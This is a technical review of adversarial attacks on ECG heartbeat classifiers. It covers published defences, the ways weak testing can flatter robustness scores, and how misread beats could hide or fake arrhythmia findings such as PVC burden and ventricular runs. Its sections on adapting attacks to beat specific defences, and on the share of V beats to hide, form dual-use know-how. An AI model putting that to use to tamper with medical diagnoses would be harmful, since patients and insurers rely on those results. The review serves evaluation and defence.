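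Chen, Si and colleagues also used a form of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified examples. Their main scores are 91.03% for MIT-BIH beats and 83.01% for CPSC2018, a collection of 12-lead recordings with nine classes. Both scores use Ma and Liang's composite of clean accuracy and average accuracy over many perturbation budgets. They report that the MIT-BIH average covers budgets up to ε = 0.3, but 91.03% matches an average up to 0.1. Averaging up to 0.3 would give a score of about 78%. Accuracy under PGD was 85.3% at ε = 0.1, 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3.

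The paper gives only composite scores for undefended networks. On MIT-BIH, CASLCNet without adversarial training scored 53.0%, slightly below the 56.8% of an ordinary residual network, so the new design offered no protection on its own. On CPSC2018, however, CASLCNet scored 46.8% and the residual network scored 18.4%.

In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) try to make a classifier use only the heart's own waves. Their method, causal physiological representation learning, uses a mask that marks the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. One encoder learns to represent the signal inside the mask, another represents the background, and the diagnosis is meant to depend only on the first representation. Further loss terms keep the two representations separate and keep the first stable when the background changes or a single-step attack alters the input.

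CPR's proof of robustness covers only changes outside the mask, but an attacker can alter the T wave as easily as the flat line after it. In tests on the PTB-XL recordings, smooth perturbations still reduced CPR's F1 score from 0.793 to 0.632, while the undefended network's score fell from 0.796 to 0.532. A network trained on the same smooth attack scored 0.712, better than CPR. CardioDefense, which tries to clean the signal before classifying it, scored 0.384, worse than no defence.

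### Combining several answers

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. This helps against attacks only if the networks have different weaknesses, and networks trained on the same task tend to have the same ones. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* trains three networks one after another and penalises each new network if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of the earlier networks. A second method, Fourier partitioning, gives two of the networks filtered versions of the signal, so they must rely on different frequencies.

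On the 2017 challenge recordings, decorrelation raised accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attack from 2.8% to 15.1% at ε = 50, in the signal units used by Han and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training of the ensemble raised it to 53.3%. Combining the two methods raised it to 58.6% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed recordings by about four percentage points. On CPSC2018, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%.

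The ensembles can also report uncertainty when their members disagree, so that a clinician can check the recording. Under attack, the ensemble that combined decorrelation and partitioning was much better at flagging its errors than the plain ensemble. But the attack was designed only to cause errors. An attack aimed at this defence would also be designed to make the three networks predict the same wrong class.

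Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the same network, and returns the most common label. Unlike the other defences, it can come with a proof. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, the limit is 0.128. Over a 187-sample beat, that is an RMS change of about 14 µV in a 1.5 mV window.

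In Jia and Liao's tests, randomised smoothing and CPR both scored 0.632 under smooth perturbations. They describe CPR as matching the certified robustness of randomised smoothing, but this score comes from only one attack, and they give no certified limit for either method.

### Accuracy before and after

Each row below gives figures from a single paper. Comparing rows with different data, attacks or budgets does not show which defence is better. "Clean" means before the attack.

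| Defence | Data | Attack and budget | Undefended, clean → attacked | Defended, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MIT-BIH beats | PGD, 100 steps, 0.1 | 93.8% → 0.0% | 91.2% → 64.7% |
| Jacobian regularisation | MIT-BIH beats | PGD, 100 steps, 0.1 | 93.8% → 0.0% | 88.5% → 50.1% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | MIT-BIH beats | PGD, 100 steps, 0.1 | 93.8% → 0.0% | 93.3% → 72.4% |
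| CASLCNet | MIT-BIH beats | PGD, 100 steps, 0.1 | Composite scores only | 92.4% → 85.3% |
| ECG-ATK-GAN | MIT-BIH beats | PGD, 0.01 | None | 99.2% → 98.4% (as reported) |
| Adversarial training | CPSC2018 recordings | PGD, 100 steps, 0.01 | 79.6% → 0.4% | 82.7% → 63.6% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | CPSC2018 recordings | PGD, 100 steps, 0.01 | 79.6% → 0.4% | 83.3% → 67.3% |
| CASLCNet | CPSC2018 recordings | PGD, 100 steps, 0.01 | Composite scores only | 84.9% → 84.9% |
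| Decorrelated ensemble | 2017 challenge recordings | PGD, 20 steps, 50 | 83.8% → 2.8% | 84.4% → 15.1% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 2017 challenge recordings | PGD, 20 steps, 50 | 83.8% → 2.8% | 83.4% → 53.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | PTB-XL recordings | Smooth, ε not stated | F1 0.796 → 0.532 | F1 0.802 → 0.632 |
| CPR | PTB-XL recordings | Smooth, ε not stated | F1 0.796 → 0.532 | F1 0.793 → 0.632 |

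### How a test can flatter a defence

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who advise testers to use several kinds of attack, adapt them to the defence and check that the attacks have converged. The ECG studies omit some of these steps.

The ensemble study used 20 PGD steps, each aimed at one of the three networks in turn, so each network was the target only six or seven times. With smooth perturbations at ε = 10, the plain ensemble's accuracy fell by about 18% of its clean value, compared with 74% for Han and colleagues' single network under an attack with three times as many steps. The ensemble paper presents this as evidence that three networks are harder to fool than one, but the shorter attack could explain part of the difference.

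A defence can also block the gradient, for example by multiplying all the network's logits by 100. Every label stays the same, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But for the beat with logits of 4 for N and 2 for V, N now leads by 200, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities of the other classes to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD leaves the beat unchanged. A loss based on the difference between logits, like Carlini and Wagner's, would still work.

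CASLCNet could cause a similar problem through its distance units. Each unit responds only to the input with the largest difference, so its gradient is zero for all the others. A logit's gradient, followed back through the layers, reaches just one of the 512 features. With five classes, the gradient of the loss reaches at most five features, and it gives PGD no information about the rest until one of them produces the largest difference. The auxiliary classifier adds an abrupt switch whenever its predicted class changes.

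To attack CASLCNet, an attacker would replace the maximum with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then test the resulting adversarial examples on the real network. For randomised smoothing, the attacker would average the gradient over many noise draws, as in expectation over transformation. An attack on the ensemble should use all three networks at each step. None of the papers reports such an attack on its own defence.

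The studies also report only untargeted results. CASLCNet's 85.3% accuracy on MIT-BIH at ε = 0.1 is an average over five balanced classes, so its sensitivity for V could be as low as 26%.

### Signs that the attack has failed

The clearest sign is a restricted attack that does more damage than a freer one. Smooth perturbations stay within the same ε as PGD, so PGD could in principle find every one of them. On Ma and Liang's undefended networks, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected. On their adversarially trained multilayer perceptron, the order reversed:

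| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under smooth perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.0% | 75.9% |
| 0.03 | 75.4% | 61.4% |
| 0.05 | 73.4% | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.1% | 24.5% |

The robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is therefore at most 24.5%, and the 57.1% is too high because PGD missed adversarial examples that exist. The best estimate counts a beat as robust only if it survives every attack, and it could be lower than the figures in both columns.

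CASLCNet shows the same sign on CPSC2018. PGD with a limit of ε = 0.01 left accuracy at its clean value of 84.9%, while MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to repeated gradient steps, reduced it to 61.3% with the same limit and number of steps. Even with ten times the limit, PGD reduced accuracy only to 74.7%. The 83.01% composite score relies on these PGD results, so it overstates the network's robustness.

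Accuracy that stays level or rises as ε grows is another warning sign. FGSM at 0.01 raised CASLCNet's accuracy from 84.9% to 86.7%, and smooth perturbations of 0.1 raised it to 86.4%. These gains are small, only seven or eight of the 450 test recordings, but an attack that follows a useful gradient should not improve accuracy at all.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack at the same perturbation limit also suggests a blocked gradient. ECG-ATK-GAN's poor result under HopSkipJump isn't clear evidence of this, because the comparison with PGD isn't fair. The PGD perturbations were limited to 0.01, while HopSkipJump, according to the paper, produced very noisy signals.

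A tester can check whether an attack works by running it with a very large perturbation limit, ε. For beats scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 lets an attack turn every beat into the same flat line by moving every sample to 0.5. The classifier then gives every beat the same label, which is right for only one beat in five if the five classes are balanced. If accuracy at ε = 0.5 stays above that 20%, the attack isn't working. None of the MIT-BIH tests uses an ε that large.

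### Which results hold up

| Result | Checks it passes | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-to-signal regularisation, MIT-BIH | 100 steps; PGD beats smooth perturbations at every budget; accuracy falls steadily | No black-box or adapted attack |
| Kachuee network with adversarial training at 0.1, MIT-BIH | Same checks; accuracy falls almost to zero | No black-box or adapted attack |
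| Multilayer perceptron with adversarial training, MIT-BIH | 100 steps | Smooth perturbations beat PGD |
| CASLCNet, MIT-BIH | PGD does more damage than the other attacks tested at 0.1 | No black-box or adapted attack |
| CASLCNet, CPSC2018 | Several kinds of attack | MI-FGSM beats PGD; accuracy sometimes rises |
| ECG-ATK-GAN | White-box and black-box attacks | Apparently no attack on the finished classifier |
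| Decorrelated ensemble | Accuracy falls below 4% at ε = 100 | Few steps; smooth perturbations beat PGD at 50 (12.1% against 15.1%) |
| CPR and randomised smoothing | Undefended baseline in the same test | One kind of attack; no stated ε in the main results |

The MIT-BIH result for noise-to-signal regularisation is the most convincing of these, because it includes an undefended baseline and shows none of the warning signs. It is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

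AutoAttack would be a sensible next test for all of these classifiers. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two improved versions of PGD, a search for the smallest change that alters the classification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, so multiplying the logits by 100 would not stop that attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* notes that many models once thought robust did much worse under AutoAttack. For heartbeats, a tester would have to prevent AutoAttack from changing the padding, and would still need an attack adapted to the defence.

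### Attacking the order of events

Hardening a classifier against altered waveforms does not protect the rest of the monitor. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) attacks a monitor that reports uncertainty by giving a set of plausible labels for each beat. If the classifier wrongly labels a V beat as N, the set may still include V, which could alert a clinician.

The monitor includes V in its set when the beat's score is no higher than a threshold. When physicians confirm that an earlier beat was V, the threshold falls if the set had included V and rises if it had not. The attacker delays or reorders earlier events so that the threshold is low when the target beat arrives. In one MIT-BIH example, this lowered the threshold from 0.959 to 0.880. The target's score was 0.906, so V dropped out of the set, although nobody had changed a waveform or a label.

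The attack removed V for four of six eligible beats with one classifier and six of ten with another, while random reordering did so 4% and 12% of the time. When the attacker could move events by at most four places instead of eight, the attack removed V for only one of the six beats with the first classifier. The samples are tiny, and both classifiers were tree-based models, not neural networks. But the attack needs only the scores and the order of events, so it could also be used against a neural network in the same monitor.

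## From misread beats to a changed diagnosis

A monitor that labels a hundred thousand beats a day summarizes them in a few findings that doctors act on, such as the share of ventricular beats, the number of runs and the longest pause. An attack that makes the network misread 60% of ventricular beats may therefore change the diagnosis for some patients but not others.

### How beats become findings

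A premature ventricular complex (PVC) is an early beat from the ventricles, and the PVC burden is the share of all beats that are PVCs. The main thresholds for burden and runs come from the European Society of Cardiology's *2022 ESC Guidelines for the management of patients with ventricular arrhythmias* (Zeppenfeld, Tfelt-Hansen and colleagues, 2022). The threshold for pauses comes from a 2018 American guideline, as given in Guideline Central's *Evaluation and Management of Patients with Bradycardia and Cardiac Conduction Delay*.

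| Finding | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| PVC burden, normal pumping | Above 10% | Regular checks of how well the heart pumps |
| PVC burden, unexplained weak pumping | At least 10% | Doctors should consider the PVCs as the cause |
| PVC burden, no symptoms | Repeatedly above 20% | Doctors may consider destroying the tissue where the beats start (catheter ablation) |
| Run | Three or more ventricular beats in a row, faster than 100 per minute | Ventricular tachycardia, called non-sustained if it stops by itself within 30 seconds |
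| Pause | More than 3 seconds without activity from the sinus node | Sinus pause |

A classifier's V count only approximates the PVC burden. The V class also includes ventricular escape beats, which come late instead of early. Fusion beats have their own class, F, so an attack that changes V labels to F lowers the measured burden if the software counts only V. This error is mostly harmless for a single beat, but repeated over many beats it could hide a high burden.

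PVC burden alone doesn't establish heart-muscle disease. Doctors usually use ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. According to Zeppenfeld and colleagues, doctors can confirm that PVCs caused a patient's weak heart muscle only if pumping improves once treatment has suppressed the PVCs. An attacker who adds false V beats to a healthy person's ECG can trigger repeated ultrasound checks, but these would still show a normal heart.

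A run can have more serious consequences. The American College of Cardiology's *2022 ESC Guidelines for Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2022), a summary of the European document, covers patients with coronary artery disease whose ejection fraction stays at or below 40% after three months of the best drug treatment. If these patients also have non-sustained ventricular tachycardia, doctors should consider an implanted defibrillator, but only if they can provoke the tachycardia in a test with catheters inside the heart. A false run could lead to that invasive test, although doctors would then use the result to decide about the implant.

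Pauses depend on timing, so changing a beat's label can't create one. The software would have to miss beats altogether, and at 75 beats per minute it would have to miss three in a row to show a gap of more than 3 seconds. An injected pulse could hide a real pause more easily, because one false beat in the middle of a 4-second pause splits it into two 2-second gaps. Even a correct measurement rarely determines treatment by itself. *Evaluating and managing bradycardia* (2020) advises against treating a patient solely because a pause or a slow heart rate passes some cutoff, and stresses the importance of symptoms.

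### Hiding a high burden

Suppose a patient has 100,000 beats in a day and 20% of them are V. If an attack makes the classifier label 60% of the V beats as N, it hides 12,000 of the 20,000, and the reported burden is 8% instead of 20%.

This calculation assumes that the attack reaches the whole recording, that the 60% figure applies to this patient, and that the classifier makes no other errors. The last assumption matters little here, because with the error rates of Zhang and colleagues' patient-wise classifier, the report would show about 19% before the attack and 8% after it.

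Under the European guidelines, a patient with a burden of 8%, no symptoms and normal pumping could go without regular follow-up. If pumping is weak, doctors would take a burden below 10% as a sign of other causes, and this could delay a treatment that might restore the heart. But the guidelines recommend repeating the recording in that case, because burden varies from day to day, so the attacker would have to alter the second recording too.

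The same success rate has different effects on other patients:

| True burden | Reported burden if 60% of V beats become N | Share of V beats the attack must hide to get below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.2% | None |
| 12% | 4.8% | More than 17% |
| 20% | 8% | More than 50% |
| 30% | 12% | More than 67% |
| 40% | 16% | More than 75% |

An average success rate of 60% can also mask large differences between patients. A patient's PVCs often start in the same place and look alike, so an attack that works on one may well work on nearly all of them. In the extreme case, the attack hides every V beat in 60% of patients and none in the others. Reports for patients with a true burden of 20% would then show either 0% or 20%, and none would show the 8% calculated from the average. This is another reason to report the success rate for each patient.

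Faking a high burden takes a lower success rate, because a healthy person has many N beats and turning one in ten into V is enough. The live experiment by Ono and colleagues fell well short of that, with 3.1 false V beats out of 161, or 1.9%. Injecting the waveform into every beat at the same success rate would have given about 8%. The 42.1% in their 2026 study is based on seven false V beats per minute, which at a heart rate of 70 is a burden of 10% for that minute.

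### Faking or hiding a run

In simulation, the waveform aimed at V succeeded with a probability of 0.562. If the classifier misreads each beat as V independently with that probability, the chance that it misreads three given beats in a row as V is 0.562³, or about 0.18. This assumes that the attacker disturbs every beat and that the pooled rate applies to N beats.

The chance of finding a false run somewhere in a recording is higher than 18%, because a run can start at many different beats. Under the same assumptions, the first run of three would be complete after about 11 beats on average, and a minute with 75 beats would contain at least one run more than 99.9% of the time. Even the 8% success rate on the volunteer would produce a run about every half hour if the attacker disturbed every beat. In long recordings, rare errors therefore matter much more for runs than for burden.

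But a run of three V labels counts as ventricular tachycardia only if the beats also come faster than 100 per minute, which means less than 0.6 seconds apart. Guideline Central's *Management of Patients With Ventricular Arrythmias* gives the same definition from a 2017 American guideline. An attack that changes only labels doesn't change the timing, so a false run at a resting rate of 75 beats per minute does not qualify. The attacker would have to wait until the patient's heart sped up, for example during exercise, or rely on software that ignores the rate.

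Software could also check the shape and timing of each beat. A PVC comes early, has no P wave before it and usually has a QRS complex lasting at least 120 milliseconds. If the network labels a beat V when it is narrow and on time, a simple rule could flag it for a person to review. An attacker who knows the rule could try to satisfy it too, but moving an R-peak takes a much larger change to the signal than fooling the network does.

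A short run of V beats is easier to hide than a long episode. If an attack turns each V beat into N with a probability of 60%, a run of three survives intact only 6% of the time. Thirty seconds at 150 beats per minute contain 75 beats, and some run of at least three would survive about 96% of the time. The monitor would still raise an alarm, but it would report several short runs instead of the more dangerous sustained tachycardia that the patient had.

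### Neighbouring beats succeed or fail together

Errors on neighbouring beats are unlikely to be independent, because the beats come from the same heart through the same electrode, and in Kachuee's method most of them share a scaling window. With their injection hardware, Ono and colleagues also scaled the waveform only once for each five-second signal, so a scaling error affected about six beats in a row.

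This kind of dependence makes it more likely that three given beats all change, and also more likely that none do. If every success raised the chance of success on the next beat to 80%, the probability of three in a row would be 0.562 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36, about twice the probability if the beats were independent. In the extreme case, the attack works on either every beat in a recording or none.

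| Event | Independent errors | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Three given N beats all become V (56.2% per beat) | 18% | 56% |
| A minute of 75 N beats contains at least one false run | Over 99.9% | 56% |
| A run of three V beats stays visible (60% hidden per beat) | 6% | 40% |

Dependence therefore helps an attacker fake a run at a particular moment, but it makes a false run somewhere in the recording less certain and real runs harder to hide. The true figures presumably lie between the two columns, but the published per-beat rates aren't enough to determine where.

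Kachuee's cuts also overlap, so neighboring beats share a stretch of the recording. Tests that alter beats after cutting can perturb that stretch differently in each beat. An attacker who edits the recording itself can change it only one way, and a change that helps the attack on one beat may hinder it on the next.

Testing the whole monitor avoids these guesses. The tester would alter the continuous recording, rerun beat detection, segmentation, classification and counting, and report each patient's burden, longest run and longest pause before and after the attack. The half-hour MIT-BIH recordings are too short to give a daily burden, but they would show how errors cluster.

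### Who would do it

In *Adversarial attacks against medical deep learning systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and Beam argued that insurance fraud could motivate attacks on medical image classifiers. If an insurer uses software to check whether a scan supports a claim, a provider has a financial reason to alter the scan so that it passes. The same reasoning applies to ECGs.

Ono and colleagues considered four kinds of attacker. The first three columns below follow their account, except for the outsider row, which is based on the interception scenario in ECGadv. The last column adds an easier way to reach the same goal.

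| Attacker | Possible motive | Access | Easier way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Avoid the cost of treatment by hiding an arrhythmia | Wears the device, but has limited means to tamper with it | Let a healthy person wear it |
| Hospital staff | Bill for unnecessary procedures by faking an arrhythmia | Maintain the device and may know the classifier | Edit the report |
| Device manufacturer | Share a hospital's illicit profits | Can build hidden hardware into the device | Change the software's output |
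| Insurer or pharmacy | Profit from a changed diagnosis | Very little, so needs an accomplice | Have the accomplice edit the report |
| Outsider who intercepts an upload | Harm the patient or the service | Can edit the file in transit | Replace the file |

The patient has only a weak motive if all they gain is a smaller bill, since their disease remains untreated. Someone whose job or insurance depends on a healthy heart would have a stronger motive.

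Equipment is a minor obstacle. The volunteer experiment used a computer, signal converters and an audio mixer, and its designers think someone with moderate skill could fit the essential parts on a small circuit board. Knowledge of the classifier is harder to get. They conclude that their attack requires a hospital staff member with physical access to the device and inside knowledge of the network.

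Such a person can usually do something simpler, such as editing the report, which needs no gradients and doesn't depend on the patient's heart rate to succeed. Adversarial examples make most sense when the attacker can alter the ECG but not the result, and when a substituted ECG would stand out. The insurance case fits best, because a dishonest doctor controls the recording sent to the insurer, but the insurer runs its own classifier and may hold earlier ECGs of the same patient. Tampering with an upload also fits if the attacker can't reach the server that stores the results.

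### What a human reader can catch

A cardiologist who reads adversarially altered beats should reach the right diagnosis even without noticing the tampering, and small panels that judged whole altered recordings mostly assigned them their original class. A swapped recording would lead the cardiologist to the wrong diagnosis, because even a correct reading would describe someone else's heart.

Human review is much better at catching false signs of disease than at finding hidden ones. Nobody reads 100,000 beats one by one, so reviewers tend to concentrate on those the software has flagged. They see the false V beats and can reject them, but they have no particular reason to look for hidden V beats among the tens of thousands labelled N.

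Showing the reviewer a random sample of the beats labelled N would help reveal a hidden burden of V beats. In the example with a true burden of 20%, about 13% of the beats labelled N after the attack are really V, so a sample of 20 would include at least one V beat 94% of the time. But sampling would almost certainly miss a single short run in a whole day, so it can't replace an accurate classifier.

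Review also fails if the reviewer is the attacker. Ono and colleagues point out that in their scenario, the person most likely to notice the noisy trace and the most likely attacker both work at the hospital. A second reader from outside the team would be a better check.

Comparison with earlier recordings helps mainly against swaps and forgeries. Looking at the trace may not be enough to expose a forgery. In a blinded test in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists sorted 50 ECGs into real and computer-generated ones and were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, about what guessing would give. The generated traces came from a system that fills in missing leads, and were not designed to fake a disease or imitate a particular patient.

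Comparing burden between recordings gives only a weak warning. A fall from 20% to 8% between two days could be natural variation, so a doctor would need several recordings, preferably from a different device.

### Known attacks and the FDA's expectations

No adversarial attack on an ECG classifier in medical care appears to have been publicly documented. The known attacks, including the one on the consenting volunteer, were experiments. The lack of documented cases is unsurprising, since such attacks face practical obstacles and attackers have easier alternatives. An attack could still have gone unnoticed, because a hidden V beat would look like one of the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

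The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless treats deliberately altered inputs as a risk that manufacturers should address. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists "model evasion" among the cybersecurity threats to AI-enabled devices. The term covers inputs crafted or modified to make a model misclassify them, such as adversarial ECGs.

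The FDA's final guidance of June 2025, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, covers the security of the whole device. It recommends that manufacturers model threats, protect the integrity of data and test their defences, including with malformed inputs and simulated break-ins. Neither document prescribes a particular attack such as PGD, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy for heartbeat classifiers.

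A manufacturer could therefore reduce the risk partly by making the recording harder to alter. If the device adds a digital signature to each file, the server can detect any later change, including an adversarial perturbation or a swapped recording. Signing doesn't protect against a signal that someone injects before the device digitises the ECG, because the device would sign the altered recording as genuine.
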